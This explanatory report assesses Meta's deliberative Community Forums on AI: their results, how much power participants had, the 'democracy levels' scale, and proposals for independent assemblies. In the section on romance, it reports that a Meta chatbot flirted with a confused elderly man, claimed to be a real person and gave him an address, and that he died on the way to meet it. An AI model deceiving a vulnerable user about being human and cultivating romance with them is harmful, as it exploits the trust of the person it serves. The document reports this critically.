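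Participants preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardised ones, and wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything. They were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without telling the user. They favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, but wanted users to know when this was happening. They found it more acceptable for an agent to help a user with a human relationship if the other person knew about it. In 2023, majorities in all four countries had opposed such help when it was hidden from the other person.

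In November 2025, Stanford brought in the AI developer Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft to join Meta in an industry-wide forum of 503 people in India and the United States. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial tasks. They were more open to these uses if agents protected privacy or left the user in control, for example by asking for approval before finalising an action. This approval step gives users a veto, but its value depends on how well they can check what the agent has already done.

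According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants still wanted cultural tailoring, but they wanted agents to ask users about their norms rather than infer them from location or language. As in 2023, they also wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI.

Meta and Stanford held a separate forum that month on AI wearables, such as glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. It had 550 participants across India and the United States, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*. Participants in both countries most wanted users to control when the devices process and record their surroundings. American participants preferred to let individuals decide how to use the devices in public, while Indian participants leaned slightly towards government rules.

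The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the American results separately. Support for glasses that record only on the user's instruction rose from 72.5 to 85.5 percent, and opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 54.7 to 72.7 percent. The lab compares participants with controls only before the event, so it is unknown how much the forum contributed to these changes.

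The same publication reports that participants viewed AI more favourably after each forum. In 2024, favourable views rose in all five countries, though by only 1.1 percentage points in South Africa, compared with 11.8 in Turkey. In 2025, they rose from 38.2 to 47.2 percent among American participants, who began considerably more sceptical than the American participants of 2023 and still finished below that group's starting level of 49.8 percent.

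Stanford announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies. Meta's list of forums, updated in June 2026, includes none from that year, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's page for a July symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, doesn't either. The forum had probably not taken place by then, and there is no sign of published results since.

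## How much power did the forums have over Meta?

The forums had no formal power over Meta, because none of the company's announcements promised to carry out participants' recommendations. Meta promised to publish the results and take them into account.

Meta made its fullest promise in November 2022, before the metaverse forum, when Harris wrote that it would release the results "along with a response and an explanation of any actions we'll take". This falls just short of a response commitment because it covers only the actions Meta takes, so Meta could keep the promise without addressing a recommendation it disliked.

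Meta promised less before the chatbot forum. In June 2023 its president of global affairs, Clegg, wrote in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* that Meta would publish the findings and use them to inform later product and policy decisions, but he didn't mention a response. Democracy Technologies, a publication that observed the forum, reports that there was no prior agreement on follow-up and that some participants seemed confused about why Meta was consulting them. When the results came out in April 2024, Meta wrote that its teams had been reviewing them to help plan future work. Before the next forum, Meta (2024) promised only to share the results early the following year.

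Governments often promise little more than Meta did. Many agree only to "consider" an assembly's recommendations, as Democracy Technologies points out, and several have then done little or nothing. But voters can pressure a government that ignores an assembly in ways they can't pressure a company. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, called this "a fair question" and said it was understandable that people wanted to see a company truly committed to using the results.

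### The democracy levels

*Democratic AI is Possible*, by Ovadya and 13 co-authors, two of them at Meta's AI research lab, has six levels for grading such promises. They describe how much of a decision an authority, such as a company, has handed over.

| Level | Who decides what |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone. |
| L1 | The company consults a democratic process when it likes, on a question it chooses, and interprets the result as it likes. |
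| L2 | The process produces a decision that is ready to use. It takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance. |
| L3 | The company has no veto, provided the decision is feasible and within the process's remit. |
| L4 | Binding processes start automatically when a set condition is met. |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes. |

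The paper puts Meta's Community Forums on AI at L1. It puts the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts at L4, because they are binding and regular, but the board's broader policy advice at L1. In 2023 Meta drew criticism for not following the board's recommendation to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, who had posted videos threatening violence against opponents. Unlike the forums, the board was not designed to represent the public.

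Moving the forums to L2 would require a different kind of output as well as a new promise. An L2 process has to produce something a company can apply directly, such as a policy or a specification for a model's behaviour. A deliberative poll produces ratings of general principles, and someone at Meta has to turn a principle such as "predictable and inoffensive by default" into rules.

The scale also doesn't distinguish between a company that must explain every refusal and one that can stay silent. Both are at L1 if they remain free to refuse, although the first is easier to hold to account. Ovadya's illustrative promise to follow any recommendation with over 70 percent support, unless doing so would break local law, would be at about L3.

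A higher level isn't always better. According to the paper, an authority could bind itself to a poor decision if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if outsiders can manipulate the process. This risk is a fair reason for Meta not to have bound itself to the results of its first experiments, but it doesn't explain why the company would avoid giving reasons for refusals.

### Ovadya's verdict and Meta's reply

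Ovadya, who had observed the metaverse forum, assessed it in WIRED in July 2023. He thought it showed that deliberation on this scale was feasible, and he saw no attempt to force a result. But participants had little agency and no contact with decision-makers, and the deliberation was sometimes shallow. Meta had also not yet explained what it would do with the results. Ovadya's own plan for an assembly on political ads had given participants both agency and contact with decision-makers.

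Meta has since credited the forums with several changes. It says the metaverse forum "played a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to people who build public worlds in Horizon. The claim is hard to assess. Harris had announced a forum about closed spaces, though participants also answered questions about public ones. None of the proposals in Stanford's announcement of the results describes such a tool, and Meta's page about the forum lists no product changes and calls it a pilot that established "proof of concept".

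The claims about the chatbot forum are broader. In Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, last updated in March 2026, the company says the forum:

- guided features that disclose AI activity, such as user notifications
- informed its approach to chatbot memory
- helped a team of designers and product experts choose a more neutral default for AI agents
- informed its product strategy through participants' concern for vulnerable users

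The neutral default does resemble something participants supported. By the end of the forum, between 65.5 and 73.3 percent of participants in each country wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default. Meta reports less about later forums. It lists findings from 2024 but no product changes, and its *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* says only that product teams receive briefings.

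In 2025 Meta and Stanford also announced reforms in response to feedback. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, Meta would publish more about how it was using the results and support a group of independent researchers to analyse the data and publish papers. The lab would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them about the findings and Meta's response. These reforms partly address Ovadya's complaint that Meta had not explained what it would do, but they didn't give participants more control over the questions or the outcome.

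Even a complete list of changes couldn't show how much influence the forums had, because nobody knows what Meta would have done without them. The researchers had a control group for participants' opinions, but no equivalent for Meta's decisions. Meta had its own reasons to want chatbots that remember their users, for example, and it presents the 2024 results as support for "a vision for personalized AI", which is the kind of product it wants to build. When participants ask for something the company already wants, its later decision to provide it is almost no evidence of their power.

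Better evidence would be a plan that Meta wrote down before a forum and reversed afterwards, or a list of every recommendation showing whether Meta accepted or refused it. Meta's pages on the forums contain neither. A recommendation that went against the company's interests would also be a better test, and the 2023 forum produced one.

### What would a 70 percent rule have required?

If Meta had promised to carry out any proposal that at least 70 percent of participants in each of the four countries supported after deliberating, it would have had to carry out four proposals, based on the results Chang and colleagues report.

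| Proposal | Lowest support in any country |
|---|---|
| Use past conversations if users know | 74.4% (Germany) |
| Use past conversations if users know and can see and delete them | 78.0% (United States) |
| Give consistent, predictable answers in chatbots meant for information | 74.8% (Spain) |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 72.8% (United States) |

None of the 38 proposals would have passed before the deliberation. Some of the extra support came from people who had started without an opinion. In Germany, support for predictable answers rose by 11.8 points while "don't know" responses fell by 11.4.

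A fifth proposal, to let users control how predictable a chatbot is, failed because support in Brazil was 69.4 percent, about two people short among the 336 Brazilian participants. If a proposal had needed to pass in only three of the four countries, this one would have succeeded, as would the proposals to use globally recognised sources and to use people's online activity with their permission, bringing the total to seven.

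If Meta had also promised to explain any refusal of a proposal with over 50 percent support in every country, the promise would have covered 20 proposals. This would have been a modest burden for a company of Meta's size, and the public would have learned much more than it does from Meta's present account.

Survey ratings differ from assembly votes, though, because participants rated each proposal separately and had no reason to think that 70 percent support would bind anyone. If they had, they might have been more careful or more strategic. Separate ratings can also conflict. Majorities in all four countries wanted chatbots to personalise answers using online activity if the user agreed, but majorities also wanted chatbots to prioritise standardised answers that didn't rely on user data. A poll leaves the company to reconcile these preferences, whereas an assembly could have combined them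 into one rule, such as standard answers by default and personalisation for users who asked for it.

### Romance and Meta's chatbots

Four proposals pass, including memory that users know about and a limit on romance. In its account of the forum's impact, Meta mentions memory, citing an "overwhelming consensus", but doesn't mention the limit. The limit had more support than the memory proposal in Brazil and Germany, and less in Spain and the United States.

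In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules for chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the version of the story carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta removed the passages allowing such conversations after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

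Horwitz (2025) reported in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that Meta had not changed the provisions allowing romantic roleplay with adults. Meta's policy document and people familiar with the chatbots' training indicated that the company treated romantic overtures as a feature of its products. The rules also placed no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people.

Horwitz's story was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had been confused at times since a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" flirted with him, assured him it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet it, and died three days later. The chat had a notice at the top that the messages were generated by AI, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. Four months after his death,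 a Reuters reporter found that Meta's chatbots still routinely offered themselves as love interests.

These rules and products clearly conflicted with what the 2023 participants wanted on romance and on chatbots that pass for human without users' knowledge. Meta had also said that participants' concern for vulnerable users informed its strategy.

The comparison doesn't prove that Meta ignored the forum. Staff may have weighed the result and decided that adults should be free to choose, a view with some support in the forum itself. The standards set out what was acceptable, which by their own description was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But the product teams were also under other strong pressures. Two people told Horwitz that in 2024 Zuckerberg scolded managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring.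 A commitment to respond to the forum would not have stopped him, but it would have required Meta to explain publicly why it was rejecting the limit on romance.

Meta's later changes mostly concern minors. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that Meta blocked romantic conversations with teenagers. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026) covers alerts to parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide, and Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) describes controls that show parents the topics of their children's chats but not the conversations. At least one change, the removal of the passages about children, followed directly from a journalist's questions. The forum had no comparable visible effect on Meta's rules about romance.

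### Who chooses the questions?

None of the forum's proposals dealt with users' ages, and all its participants were adults, so it could not have directly settled the question of children, the subject that caused Meta the most trouble two years later.

Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics together with Stanford, according to Democracy Technologies. Stanford's involvement gives outsiders some influence over the wording, but the other two parties worked for Meta, whose products were under discussion. Canning Malkin, a researcher who studies how global citizens' assemblies set their agendas, told the publication that governments do much the same when they fit deliberation to the politics of the moment, which limits its possible results before anyone has picked the participants or experts. Democracy Technologies adds that private firms' involvement complicates the problem further.

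Meta's preference for broad principles gives it more freedom in how it acts on the results. Meta says it focused the 2023 forum on such principles so that it could return to the results as the technology changed. This is reasonable in a fast-moving field, where a rule about one product could soon be useless. But if a principle has no deadline, no one can show that the company is late in acting on it. The company can also cite a broad principle in support of many decisions, without anyone being able to show that a particular decision broke it.

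The wearables forum came closest to asking about power, since one of its guiding questions was who should decide the rules. American participants supported letting workplaces and schools set rules for AI glasses on their premises, while Indian participants also strongly supported a role for government there. Meta does not report whether participants wanted a citizens' panel to decide, or how much say they thought Meta should have.

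### Advice, a first step or borrowed legitimacy?

The simplest defence of the forums is that they give a company better advice. BIT says they are feasible to run, allow informed discussion and produce recommendations a company can act on. Clegg contrasts them with ordinary user surveys, which ask people for impressions of subjects they may know little about. Rose told Democracy Technologies that it "can only be a good thing" to base Meta's work on more diverse and democratic views. If the aim is advice, the lack of a binding commitment is not a flaw, because companies don't normally promise to follow their advisers' recommendations.

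*Democratic AI is Possible* argues more ambitiously that such experiments can build the skills and institutions needed to share power. It warns that taking on too much at once can backfire, and says that comparing a company with its rivals or its own past is often more useful than comparing it with an ideal. It responds to people who think governments should simply regulate by arguing that companies know more about their systems and can act faster, and that methods developed in industry could later be used in government. It also argues that sharing some decisions would hurt a company less than complying with regulation after the fact, being broken up or losing public trust.

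Meta's record so far gives this argument limited support. Between 2022 and 2025 the company moved from one product area to another, brought in other firms and began to disclose more. But its promises to participants didn't get stronger, and the one it made before the metaverse forum was arguably the strongest. A company may need practice before it shares power, but practice doesn't seem to give it a reason to do so.

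Critics worry that a company can gain legitimacy from a forum without giving anything up. Most participants in the metaverse forum were confident that Meta would take the results seriously, though it had not yet announced any decision. Such trust can make a company look more accountable than it is. *Democratic AI is Possible* recognises this risk and offers its levels partly to expose organisations that claim to be more democratic than they are.

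Even Siu, who helps lead the Stanford lab and was the contact author for the 2023 results, called voluntary experiments insufficient. In *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025), Siu took the reports about Meta's chatbot rules as a reminder that small groups often set such rules in private, and asked policymakers to create frameworks that encourage deliberation. The article describes Meta's forums as a promising example but doesn't mention that participants in one of them had supported a limit on romance. This omission makes the problem look like a lack of public input, when Meta already had directly relevant input.

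Others, including Gowder and Frazier, would give citizens or users real authority over companies' policies. A law can settle questions that a forum leaves open. American participants in 2023 were split over how often a chatbot should identify itself, but Horwitz reports that New York law requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Getting a legislature to give citizens such power would be difficult, and companies would resist it. Meta supported federal legislation that would have stopped states from regulating AI at all, but it failed in Congress.

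The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, want an assembly that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) is about how fast companies should develop the most powerful systems. It compares the race between laboratories, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, which is worth more to each of them than a hare. But if one leaves to chase a hare, the others get nothing, so each stays only if they trust the rest to stay. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do.

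If the AI race is a stag hunt, in which each player would cooperate if it trusted the others to do the same, the players need assurance more than coercion. They need an observer they all trust to verify that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace. Landemore and Tang argue that when laboratories engage their own evaluators and set the risk thresholds, the evaluations can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. A similar objection applies to Meta's forums, because Meta chose the countries, helped write the questions and reported on its own response.

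Independence would remove that conflict of interest, but it wouldn't by itself give an assembly power. The argument depends on companies and governments preferring a shared slowdown to a lead over their rivals. If one of them valued the lead more, it would have no reason to wait for the others, however credible the assembly was as a witness. An independent assembly might also have less access to the companies' internal information than a company-run forum, unless a law or an agreement required the companies to share it.
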